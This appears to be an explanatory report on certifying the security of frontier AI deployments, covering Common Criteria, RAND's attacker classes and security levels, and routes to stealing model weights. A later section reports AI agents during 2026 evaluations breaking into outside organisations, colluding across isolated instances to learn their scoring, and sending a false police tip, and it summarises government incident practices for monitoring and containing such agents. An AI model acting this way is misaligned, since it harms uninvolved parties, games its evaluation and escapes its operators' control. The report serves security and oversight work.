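# Security certification of frontier AI deployments and the threat models behind it

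## What does it mean to certify the security of an AI deployment?

Certifying the security of an AI deployment means formally judging that a running AI model and the facility and organisation around it meet a stated standard of protection against stated attackers. The judgement is made by a body independent of the company concerned. This report covers deployments of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art.

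Governments and banks have bought security-certified smart cards, firewalls and operating systems for decades. A frontier AI deployment is harder to certify because it is much larger, it changes often, its parts frequently belong to different companies, and a thief who steals one set of files has most of what the developer spent its money on.

### The parts of a deployment

A trained model is stored as files of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. To run the model, serving software loads the weights from storage into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. It then passes each user's request to the chips and returns the answer. The weights of a large model do not fit on one chip, so operators split them across many, and intermediate results cross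 the network between machines.

The machines sit in a facility with locks, cameras, power, cooling and maintenance crews. The staff include engineers who can change the serving software, administrators who hold the keys, and technicians who swap failed parts. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates the model (the trained network and its weights) from the system (the model built into an application with an interface, data pipelines and filters). For security purposes, a deployment is broader than either because it also includes the building and the people.

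Who controls these parts depends on where the model runs. Four arrangements are usual.

| Arrangement | Who runs the building and machines | Who runs the serving software | Whose staff might reach the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | The developer, often with contractors | The developer | The developer's staff and contractors |
| Rented cloud machines | The cloud provider | The developer | The developer's staff, and the provider's unless encryption or hardware keeps them out |
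| Cloud provider's model platform | The cloud provider | The cloud provider, under contract with the developer | Mainly the provider's staff |
| Internal use only | Either company | The developer | The developer's staff, who are also the users |

On a model platform such as Amazon Bedrock, the cloud provider holds a copy of the weights and offers models from several developers through its own service. One model often runs in two or three of these arrangements at once. A thief needs to steal only the least protected copy, so certifying the best-protected one gives little assurance that the model's weights are safe.

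Internal use is the easiest kind of deployment to overlook because there are no customers to ask questions. A developer may use a new model internally before releasing it, and the weights are as easy to steal then as after release. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues argue that outside scrutiny should extend to internal deployments and cover a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance together.

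### Security and safety

Security here means protection against theft (such as an engineer leaving with the model's weights), tampering, unauthorised use and failures of containment, in which a model acting as an agent gets out of the environment its operators set for it. Model safety is a separate subject and covers harmful answers, such as dangerous instructions that a paying customer coaxes out of a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues make much the same distinction, listing information security separately from intentional misuse, unintended model behaviour and social harms such as addiction.

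Security and safety overlap somewhat. Hurel and colleagues list jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its own refusals, as a security risk alongside model theft. A thief who has the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, so a security failure can undo safety work. A workable rule for a certificate is that a question belongs to safety if settling it would require the evaluator to judge the content of the model's answers.

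### How certification differs from its neighbours

Companies use several terms for outside scrutiny almost interchangeably, but the differences matter to anyone relying on the result. The broad term is conformity assessment, which *Conformity assessment*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, defines as demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. It includes a supplier's own declaration, testing, inspection and certification, among other activities.

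Certification requires a third party, unlike a self-declaration, in which the company assesses itself. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020, as Gaia-X's *Certification* reproduces it, defines certification as "third-party attestation" about the thing under assessment. "Attestation" here means any formal statement that something fulfils its requirements. Hardware engineers use the word more narrowly, for a signed statement that a chip produces about which firmware and software it is running, and this narrower sense is the common one in discussions of AI security.

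An audit also involves an outsider, but it need not end in a yes or no. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The audit produces a report with findings and a stated level of confidence. A certifying body can use this report as evidence, but it also decides whether the target passes a fixed standard, and it can later suspend or withdraw that decision.

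A penetration test is narrower still, with hired specialists attacking a system within an agreed scope and time and reporting how far they got. If they fail, the client learns only that these specialists did not get in within those limits. An evaluator may do penetration testing as part of certification, along with reading designs and inspecting the site where engineers build the product.

In government authorisation, an official reviews a system, weighs its remaining risk against the need for it, and decides whether an agency may put its data there. FedRAMP, the US federal programme for cloud services, works towards decisions of this kind. A certificate can inform the decision but doesn't settle it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page warns buyers against treating a technical assessment as the only measure of risk, and lists the vendor's reputation, reliability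 and country of origin as other factors to consider.

### Who does what in a certification scheme

The clearest working example of a certification scheme is Common Criteria, under which accredited laboratories test IT products and member countries recognise one another's certificates. Its rulebook, Common Criteria (2022), is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), published in May 2026, is a newer edition of the standard's first part. Both the ISO/IEC committees and the group of governments that runs the recognition arrangement set the standard.

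The other roles each have a part in the evaluation process, which CC Users Forum's *What is the CC evaluation process?* describes step by step. A vendor engages an accredited laboratory and hands over the product with its supporting evidence. The laboratory, as evaluator, examines and tests the product. The vendor may fix problems as they come up, so a product that passes may have done badly at first. The laboratory then reports to the certifying body, which oversees the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The vendor pays the laboratory that judges its product, which is an obvious weak point, and the certifying body's oversight is the main defence against it.

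Someone also has to check that the laboratories know their business. That is the accreditor, who certifies no products and vouches only for the competence and impartiality of those who assess them. In the United States, according to NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP*, a laboratory must successfully complete a commercial evaluation every year under the eye of the national scheme, which assigns points for the issues it identifies. (Common Criteria itself uses "accreditor" in another sense, for the official who accepts a system for use in a particular place.)

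The last role is the party that relies on the certificate, which Common Criteria calls the "risk owner". Common Criteria lists three checks for the risk owner: that the security problem described in the certified documents matches their own, that their environment meets the conditions set for it, and that whoever installs and operates the product follows the vendor's guidance. If any check fails, the risk owner cannot rely on the assurance. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* page, every certificate must come with a certification report and a security target to make these checks possible. The security target specifies which security properties the laboratory evaluated.

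The authority to issue security certificates can also move from one body to another. According to atsec, a testing company that runs its own certification body, the national schemes of EU countries have not been allowed to issue new Common Criteria certificates since March 2026, and a single EU-wide scheme called EUCC has replaced them. Which body should have the corresponding authority over frontier AI is an open question that depends on laws and voluntary agreements governments were still revising in 2026.

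Common Criteria has mostly certified small products. Its *Certified Products List* includes an undated tally of 1,786 current products, of which 712 are chips, smart cards and related devices and 39 are operating systems. The list has no category for data centres, cloud services or AI models.

### Threat models and targets of evaluation

A threat model is a list of assets, attackers, the attackers' resources and access, and assumptions. Common Criteria has a formal version called the security problem definition.

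- **Threats.** Each consists of an adverse action by a threat agent on an asset. Authors can describe the agent by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. "A paid hacker with substantial skill and standard equipment copies the weights over the network" is a threat in this sense; "hacking" is too vague to be one.
- **Organisational policies.** These are rules that the operator or a legislature imposes whatever the threat, such as a national standard for encryption.
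- **Assumptions.** These concern the surroundings: that a device provides a hardware root of trust (a component whose correct behaviour all later checks presuppose), that nobody connects the product to an untrusted network, that users do not write down their passwords.

Evaluators take the assumptions as true. In the words of the standard, assumptions are "not tested in any way". An evaluator may object to an assumption that is plainly unrealistic for the type of product, but does not check whether it holds at a particular site.

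The target of evaluation is exactly what the certificate covers. It may be a whole product, part of one, or several together, and Common Criteria warns against presenting an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole. The target's boundary also includes its configuration, so if the guidance permits several settings, each must meet the requirements. Everything outside the boundary is the operational environment, including any third-party component for which the evaluator cannot get evidence. The documents simply state, as a condition on the environment, that such a component works as intended. For a model on rented machines, that condition could apply to the accelerator's firmware and the cloud provider's management software.

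The certificate is therefore conditional. If the target meets its requirements and the environment meets the conditions set for it, together they counter the listed threats. The evaluator provides evidence only that the target meets its requirements. The drafters excluded the environment from the evaluation because checking it costs time and money, another evaluation may already have covered parts of it, and their methods suit IT products better than guards and contracts. One condition they give as an example is that no administrator behaves maliciously. They note that a buyer can back this up with penalties in employment contracts, but the evaluation does not check it.

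Within the boundary, Common Criteria separates functional requirements from assurance requirements. Functional requirements describe what the target does to protect the assets, such as encrypting the weights in storage. Assurance requirements describe how the evaluator gains confidence that it does so, perhaps by reading source code or perhaps only by testing from outside. A single grade can easily obscure the difference between strong protection with thin evidence and modest protection with excellent evidence.

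A security certificate applies to a specified target, a list of attackers and a set of assumptions, so a developer can call its deployment "certified" under very different conditions. Suppose the developer runs its model on rented cloud machines. One certificate might cover only the serving software and its login system, consider only a criminal attacking over the internet with ordinary tools, and assume that the cloud provider's technicians are honest. Another might also cover the machines, the building and the staff of both companies, and include a technician paid by a foreign intelligence service among the attackers. If such a technician copied the weights from a server, the first certificate would still be accurate, because the theft violated one of its assumptions. Under the second, the theft would mean that a security control had failed or the evaluator had made a mistake, and someone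 would be accountable.

Calling a deployment secure means nothing until the certifying body specifies the attacker and the boundary of what it certifies. The American research institute RAND has published a common scale of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Frontier AI has no equivalent for the boundary, and the Common Criteria model fits it badly. Under Common Criteria, the risk owner installs a product on its own premises and can meet the certificate's assumptions about the surroundings by adding a firewall or locking a room. The customers and governments who would rely on a certificate for a frontier deployment don't control the facility where it runs. They can neither meet nor inspect assumptions about that facility, so a certificate that depends on them gives much less assurance. This is a reason to draw the boundary wide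 enough to include the facility and the staff.

Certifying each component of a deployment separately is not enough to certify the whole. Common Criteria has rules for building one evaluated component on another, mainly for smart-card software on an evaluated chip. But the upper layer may depend on functions of the lower one that the earlier evaluation did not cover. A cloud stack has many more layers than a smart card, and more companies are responsible for them.

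### Published weights

A scheme of this kind largely excludes models whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, because they have no boundary to secure. Users can run these models on their own hardware, where it is harder for the developer to see how they use them, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out. Theft of the weights, the central threat for a closed model, is no longer relevant, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Certification can still cover narrower claims, such as that one company's service built on an open model protects its customers' data, or that a downloaded file matches the one the developer released. Hurel and colleagues also restrict their framework to closed models.

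### Four open questions

For closed models, the value of a certificate depends on four questions. The first is whether a developer should have to analyse potential attackers before designing the architecture. Common Criteria takes the threat list as given and does not cover how to derive it, so a developer could design its data centre first and then write a threat list to fit it.

The second question is what stages certification should have, because Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. The third is verifiability, meaning which security claims an outsider can check and which others must take on the developer's word. The last concerns models that run on someone else's machines, where the evidence may come from the hardware itself. What does a root of trust in a cloud provider's data centre prove about the model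 running there, and to whom?

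## Who are the attackers, and what are they after?

Much of the work on attacks against frontier AI starts from RAND (2024), a study of how someone might steal a model's weights and what it would take to stop them. RAND sorted attackers into five classes, listed the routes to the weights, asked experts which classes could use which routes, and used the answers to define five levels of protection. The study covers only theft, copying and imitation of the weights, but a deployment contains other things worth attacking. In the summer of 2026, developers also disclosed that their own agents had entered outside systems, a kind of attack that RAND's classes do not describe.

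### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each class describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it, so the same intelligence agency can run a routine operation at OC4 and a top-priority one at OC5. A capable hacker group that only sends out untargeted attacks counts as OC2. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it. The figures are rough upper limits for each class.

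| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
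| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure. An insider has far fewer resources but real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
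| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, reprinted these definitions without change.

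The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5, so a system that holds against OC4 may be far from holding against OC5. Each budget covers only one operation. A state that already has the tools and stolen credentials pays little extra to use them again, which is why RAND warns against rating a system by what it would cost to build an attack on it from scratch. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

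OC3 includes both criminal gangs and the developer's own employees. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences overlap only in part. An evaluator testing a claim of protection against OC3 therefore has to test against both, and a team that attacks only from outside leaves the insider threat untested.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND defines an attack vector as a single technique that brings an attacker closer to a model's weights. A real operation usually combines several. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that never became public. It listed 38 vectors in nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same categories to the know-how behind a model and listed 44 vectors.

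| Category | Vectors for weights (2024) | Vectors for know-how (2026) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Exploiting a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about (a zero-day) |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | Using a flaw in the login software |
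| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 | Finding a second, less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the serving machine run code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Wiretapping, or reading signals that equipment leaks |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | Corrupting equipment or code that the developer buys in |
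| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Bribery, extortion, or placing an agent as a job candidate |

The first four categories are ordinary computer break-ins and account for only 15 of the 38 vectors. A penetration test over the internet reaches few of the others. RAND stresses that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because each can be a separate path to the weights. Some of these paths are cheap. A $180 USB cable, on sale to anyone, can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

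### From attackers to security levels

RAND asked its experts to score how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score is the rough likelihood that one operation by that class would succeed with the vector in the real world, taking into account whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND fixed several conditions so that every expert answered the same question.

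- The victim is an average technology company with ordinary defences, except where the technique exists to beat a particular defence. In that case the defence is in place.
- Success means real progress towards the weights. Taking over a random office laptop with no useful permissions does not count.
- The score describes the member of the class who is best at that technique.

A low score for a single operation can understate the risk from a class of attacker that mounts many. If each operation had a 10 per cent chance of success and the class mounted ten independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent.

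The security levels follow from the scores. RAND placed each protective measure in the lowest level whose matching attacker class scored above 1 on the attack that the measure counters. If a technique scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, for example, the measures against it would first appear at level 4. Eight of the 38 vectors are out of reach for the first three classes and feasible for OC4 or OC5, and RAND suggests that many companies may not have them in view. The researchers then adjusted the levels with the experts, partly to allow for defences that back one another up. The five levels are cumulative:

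- SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2).
- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3).
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5).

RAND words its definition of SL5, the highest level, more weakly than the others, and wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve it. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND also described its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a certifying body cannot simply use them as a checklist. Other groups have since written control sets for SL3 and SL5 that are intended for that use.

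### How firm are the estimates?

RAND's scores are expert judgements, collected with some care. RAND interviewed 32 people, of whom fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four more had done so before. Only two of the 32 specialised in insider threats. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. RAND showed them draft scores and asked for corrections, then brought some of them together in workshops to debate the scores. The published figures are rough estimates of the centre of opinion, not calculated averages. The draft scores may well have influenced the experts' answers, though RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong.

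Experts largely agreed about ordinary computer break-ins and the three weaker attacker classes. They disagreed more about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence, and OC4 and OC5 attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation. A certificate that cites SL2 therefore has near consensus behind it, while SL4 and SL5 are compromises between experts who disagreed.

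RAND gives reasons to think that the scores are too low for the strongest attackers. Most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told the researchers that the great majority of the state operations they knew of were never made public. RAND also mostly assumed that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret, so a developer whose own government uses state power against it faces a harder problem than the scores suggest.

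Another weakness is that the scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND expected some to change. The classes measure attackers in people, weeks and dollars, but software agents that can do part of a specialist's work would let a small group mount an operation that the table assigns to a larger one. A 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the old headcounts but used new feasibility judgements from 20 experts, gathered in an exercise built around a May 2025 workshop. The experts answered yes or no for each technique, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale, so a high score reflects how many experts thought an attack feasible rather than how likely it is to work.

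### What else is worth attacking

RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of all the money, data and research that went into a model, and because they are relatively easy to defend, since the files run to terabytes and few people need to read them in full. This focus doesn't mean that other assets are unimportant.

| Asset | What an attacker does | In RAND's 2024 study? |
|---|---|---|
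| Weights | Copies the files | Yes |
| Algorithmic insights | Learns the techniques used to build the model | No |
| The model's abilities, visible in its outputs | Trains an imitation on its answers | Yes |
| Integrity of the model and its training data | Plants hidden behaviour or spoils a training run | No |
| Availability | Stops the model from running | No |
| Customer data | Reads prompts, documents and answers | No |
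| Use of the model | Runs it through a stolen account | No |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) study algorithmic insights, which they define as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. To benefit from the method, the thief needs the chips, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them.

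Insights are also harder to guard, since they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Workshop participants said that some of the most valuable could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The study introduces six vectors specific to insights: drawing information out of someone in conversation, former employees, looking over a shoulder at a screen, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights. Its list of 44 vectors also drops some of the earlier 38, such as password guessing, and adds others, such as leaks through coding assistants. The experts rated several routes as feasible even for an amateur, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees.

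The paper uses separate scales for weights and insights, and suggests that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. A certificate listing only "SL4" would then mislead anyone concerned about the insights.

Copying a model through its outputs requires no break-in and can begin with a normal customer account. RAND lists two forms of this attack. In extraction, the attacker works out the model's parameters from its responses, and in distillation, the attacker trains another model on its answers. RAND's SL3 measures include a cap on queries per set of credentials, but an attacker with many accounts could get around it. Experts agreed mainly that they did not know how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

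RAND set aside tampering and sabotage, including the poisoning of training data, because they are less likely to be steps in a weight theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes them. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its adversary is essentially RAND's OC5, an operation comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise ahead of anything public, but with broader aims. This adversary may want to steal the model or the research behind it, corrupt the data that goes into it, learn from its answers, or stop a rival state's developer from getting ahead.

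The draft's main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, where most of a model's value comes from internal use. Such a deployment does not need an internet connection, which makes it easier to defend in one respect. RAND thought in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But the Task Force acknowledges that reliably detecting poisoned data is still a research problem, and that the best available defences are not enough against a sophisticated adversary. A certificate at this level could confirm that a developer isolates and screens incoming data, but not that the data is clean.

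Customer data passes through the same machines as the weights but needs different protection, because several of the strongest defences for weights rely on the weights being large. If the link out of a secure area is slow, a thief needs a very long time to copy terabytes of weights through it. A customer's contract or a set of passwords is only a few kilobytes and would pass through the same link unnoticed. A deployment can therefore be secure against weight theft and still leave customer data exposed.

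An attacker can also use the model through someone else's account instead of stealing the weights. This may be the better option for an attacker who lacks the chips to run a large model. An employee's login is more valuable than a customer's because it may give access to versions of the model without the usual monitoring or filters. A security certificate should cover protection against stolen logins, since an evaluator can test it without judging the model's answers.

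### Insiders, suppliers and the cloud provider

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An employee acting alone is an OC3 threat. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed, blackmailed or placed in the job is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, which combines the employee's access with the service's money and expertise. A threat model that lists "disgruntled employee" and "foreign state" as separate attackers can omit this combination, which is arguably the most dangerous one.

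Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues propose graded vetting for staff but leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough to guard against a top state adversary without the government's help.

Some suppliers are easier for an attacker to reach than others. The experts in the 2026 study rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible for every class of attacker, because most AI development relies on open-source code to which almost anyone can contribute. They rated hardware tampering as much harder for OC1 and OC2, since it takes physical access or a relationship with the manufacturer. Software suppliers therefore belong in even a modest threat model. In RAND's 2024 benchmarks, however, a developer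 reviews its software and vendors at the lower levels and monitors the whole supply chain only from SL3 up. Thiergart and colleagues also count training data as part of the supply chain because, like a server, it comes from outside and can carry an attack.

Neither RAND list has a separate entry for the cloud provider. The closest entries are "services and equipment the organization uses" and vendors with access to information. At SL1, RAND even counts a cloud provider's data centre as a protection. That is sensible against amateurs, because a large provider guards its buildings better than most AI companies could. Stronger attackers, however, can use the provider as a way in. Its management software controls many customers' machines, so one intrusion there may reach all of them, and its technicians handle the servers. The provider might also deliberately act against the developer, because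 it trains competing models or because its government orders it to.

These cases call for different defences. Background checks on technicians, for example, don't protect against a court order. A threat model for a rented deployment should name the provider as a possible attacker and state which of these cases it covers. Whether the hardware can keep out the company that owns it is a separate technical question.

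### The model as a source of attack

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without direction from an outside attacker. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them.

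*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

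The same writer counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. He believes the true number is above 80 and says that about half reached an outside party, including Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms. He compiled the totals himself, and his company has an interest in the subject. The delays he lists matter more to a certifying body, because they show that whatever monitoring was in place did not produce a quick warning. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there.

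On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity) responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

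The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. A lawyers' summary in The National Law Review explains that in an ordinary cybersecurity incident someone attacks a system, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the attack. The definition also covers actions other than hacking, such as making an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders without permission. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

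The definition excludes actions that an attacker causes by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads (a prompt injection) or by planting a backdoor in the model, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. This is a reasonable way to divide the subject, since a hijacked agent is a tool of an ordinary attacker and NIST is working on the excluded cases. The TechRadar writer, however, calls the exclusion a blind spot. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for one guide on cyberattacks involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The plans follow a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the publication of the workshop's findings on 2 November.

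A threat model for certification needs to cover both kinds, because both can cause the same damage and investigators may not know at first which they are dealing with. To tell them apart, investigators need a full record of what the agent read and did.

The agencies' ten practices are voluntary, and they fall into five stages:

- **Prepare.** Developers give agents the least access they need, restrict their network connections, assess the risk before a run starts, and build ways to stop them quickly. The agencies tell them to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.
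- **Detect.** Developers monitor agents' actions and reasoning, keep the monitors and logs out of the agents' reach, and test the monitors by attacking them.
- **Respond.** They preserve the evidence, shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, and revoke any credentials the agents obtained.
- **Recover.** They restart only after checking that containment works and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident.
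- **Report.** They notify affected parties and the government, and share information publicly.

The first stage singles out two dangers that link this subject to theft: an agent copying model weights, and an agent running a model where nobody is monitoring it.

RAND's scale has no obvious place for a misaligned or compromised model, which has no budget or employer, starts with an insider's access, and varies in skill from model to model. Thiergart and colleagues treat such models as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect the defences to overlap substantially with those against states, but their first draft contains no measures specific to the problem. The comparison with a human insider is useful for access rights and logging. It is less useful for deterrence, because dismissal and prosecution are no threat to a model, and hundreds of copies can act together within hours.

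The incidents also add to the list of assets to protect. Weight theft harms the developer, but these incidents harmed organisations with no part in the evaluation, and a threat model that lists only the developer's assets leaves them out. Untested assumptions, which Common Criteria allows, are especially risky here. "The test environment has no internet connection" is the kind of condition a developer would list as an assumption, and at Anthropic it was false. An evaluator can check it directly by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment.

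## Should the threat analysis come before the architecture?

Common Criteria does not require a developer to analyse threats before designing a data centre's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its buildings, machines, networks and software, including which parts can exchange data.

Security engineers disagree about whether to analyze threats before designing the architecture. Some want to identify the attackers first. Others start from general principles and catalogues of proven controls, because nobody can list every attacker in advance. A third approach is to write a rough threat model, use it to settle the decisions that are hardest to reverse, and revise it as the design develops. This approach suits frontier AI best, mainly because buildings and chips take years to obtain. But almost nobody has tested the three approaches against one another, so the case for the third rests on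 argument and a few examples.

### Starting with the threats

Common Criteria has a formal chain of reasoning that runs from threats to product features. The vendor sets it out in the security target. An invented example for a frontier deployment would look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Security problem (threats, policies, assumptions) | An administrator acting alone copies the weights from storage |
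| Objective for the target | No one person can decrypt the weights |
| Objective for the environment | The developer vets everyone who can approve decryption |
| Functional requirement | The key server releases the key only after two authorised people approve |
| Summary specification | A description of the software that checks the approvals |

Every threat needs at least one objective that counters it, and every objective for the target must trace back to at least one threat or policy. Only objectives for the environment can support an assumption. The vendor must justify each link in writing. An evaluator can follow the links in both directions to find threats that nothing counters and features that serve no purpose.

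Carmakers follow a similar order. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, engineers define the system (a braking controller, say), analyse the threats to it, set security goals, and then write a concept that assigns requirements to parts of the design. But the initial definition includes a preliminary architecture, so the engineers have a rough design before they analyse threats. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body, also encourages authors to think about threats from the start of a specification.

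For a certifying body, the main argument for doing the threat analysis first is that without a list of threats it can check only whether controls exist. Suppose a developer encrypts its weights in storage. An evaluator confirms that encryption is on and that the keys are long enough, and the deployment passes. But on most machines the weights are decrypted while the model runs, and an administrator of the serving machine may be able to copy them from memory. If the threat list includes an administrator copying the weights from a running server, the evaluator can see that encryption in storage does not protect against it.

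Chertoff Group's *Defensible Safety and Security Programs in the AI Age* advises companies that must defend their choices to a regulator to document why they chose their controls and to tie each choice to a risk they have identified. It also warns against investing too heavily in a specific framework that might not survive the next two years. The consultancy has an interest in this conclusion because it advises companies on such matters, but a written threat analysis does remain useful when the standard changes.

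RAND's protection levels for AI know-how describe what an organisation would probably need if it wanted to secure a particular insight against an adversary of a particular capability. The organisation therefore has to choose the adversary before it can work out what it needs.

The weakness of this approach is that a threat list contains only what its writers thought of. RAND's 2024 attacker classes, for example, do not cover a developer's own agents.

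### Starting with controls and design principles

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) compares three ways to organise the defence of frontier AI and recommends starting with the functional approach. An organisation using this approach lists the activities it must carry out regardless of who attacks, such as governance and insider security, decides what outcome each should achieve, and chooses controls to match. With the threat-based approach, it instead collects the techniques that attackers use and prepares defences against each.

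Their main argument is that cross-cutting protections help against threats nobody has identified yet and remain useful as the technology changes. They also favored the functional approach because it was the easiest to adopt in 2023. They regard the approaches as complementary, so their paper gives only limited support for skipping threat analysis.

General design principles strengthen the argument. Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access it needs. A small trusted base means relying on as little hardware and software as possible for security, so that fewer flaws can break it. Both limit the damage from attackers the threat analysis missed. An agent in an environment with no route to the internet cannot break into another company over the internet, whether or not its developer expected it to try.

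A catalogue of controls is also easier to audit than a chain of reasoning. NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, has about 1,000 controls in 20 families, and many auditors already know it. Developers who implement the same controls are reasonably easy to compare, which may not be true if each writes its own threat analysis.

But a catalogue gives little help in deciding which control deserves the most money. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that a functional approach can make it difficult to set priorities and to judge how well the controls cover the threats. Catalogues also reflect the systems their writers had in mind. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, argues that common data-centre standards do not fit facilities that train frontier models, where capable states and sophisticated insiders are among the likely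 attackers. FAI recommends overlays, which add to and adjust an existing baseline. Writing an overlay requires a threat model to identify what the baseline lacks.

People who start from a catalogue of controls often consider threats soon afterwards. For example, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from the NIST catalogue to counter 31 attack vectors.

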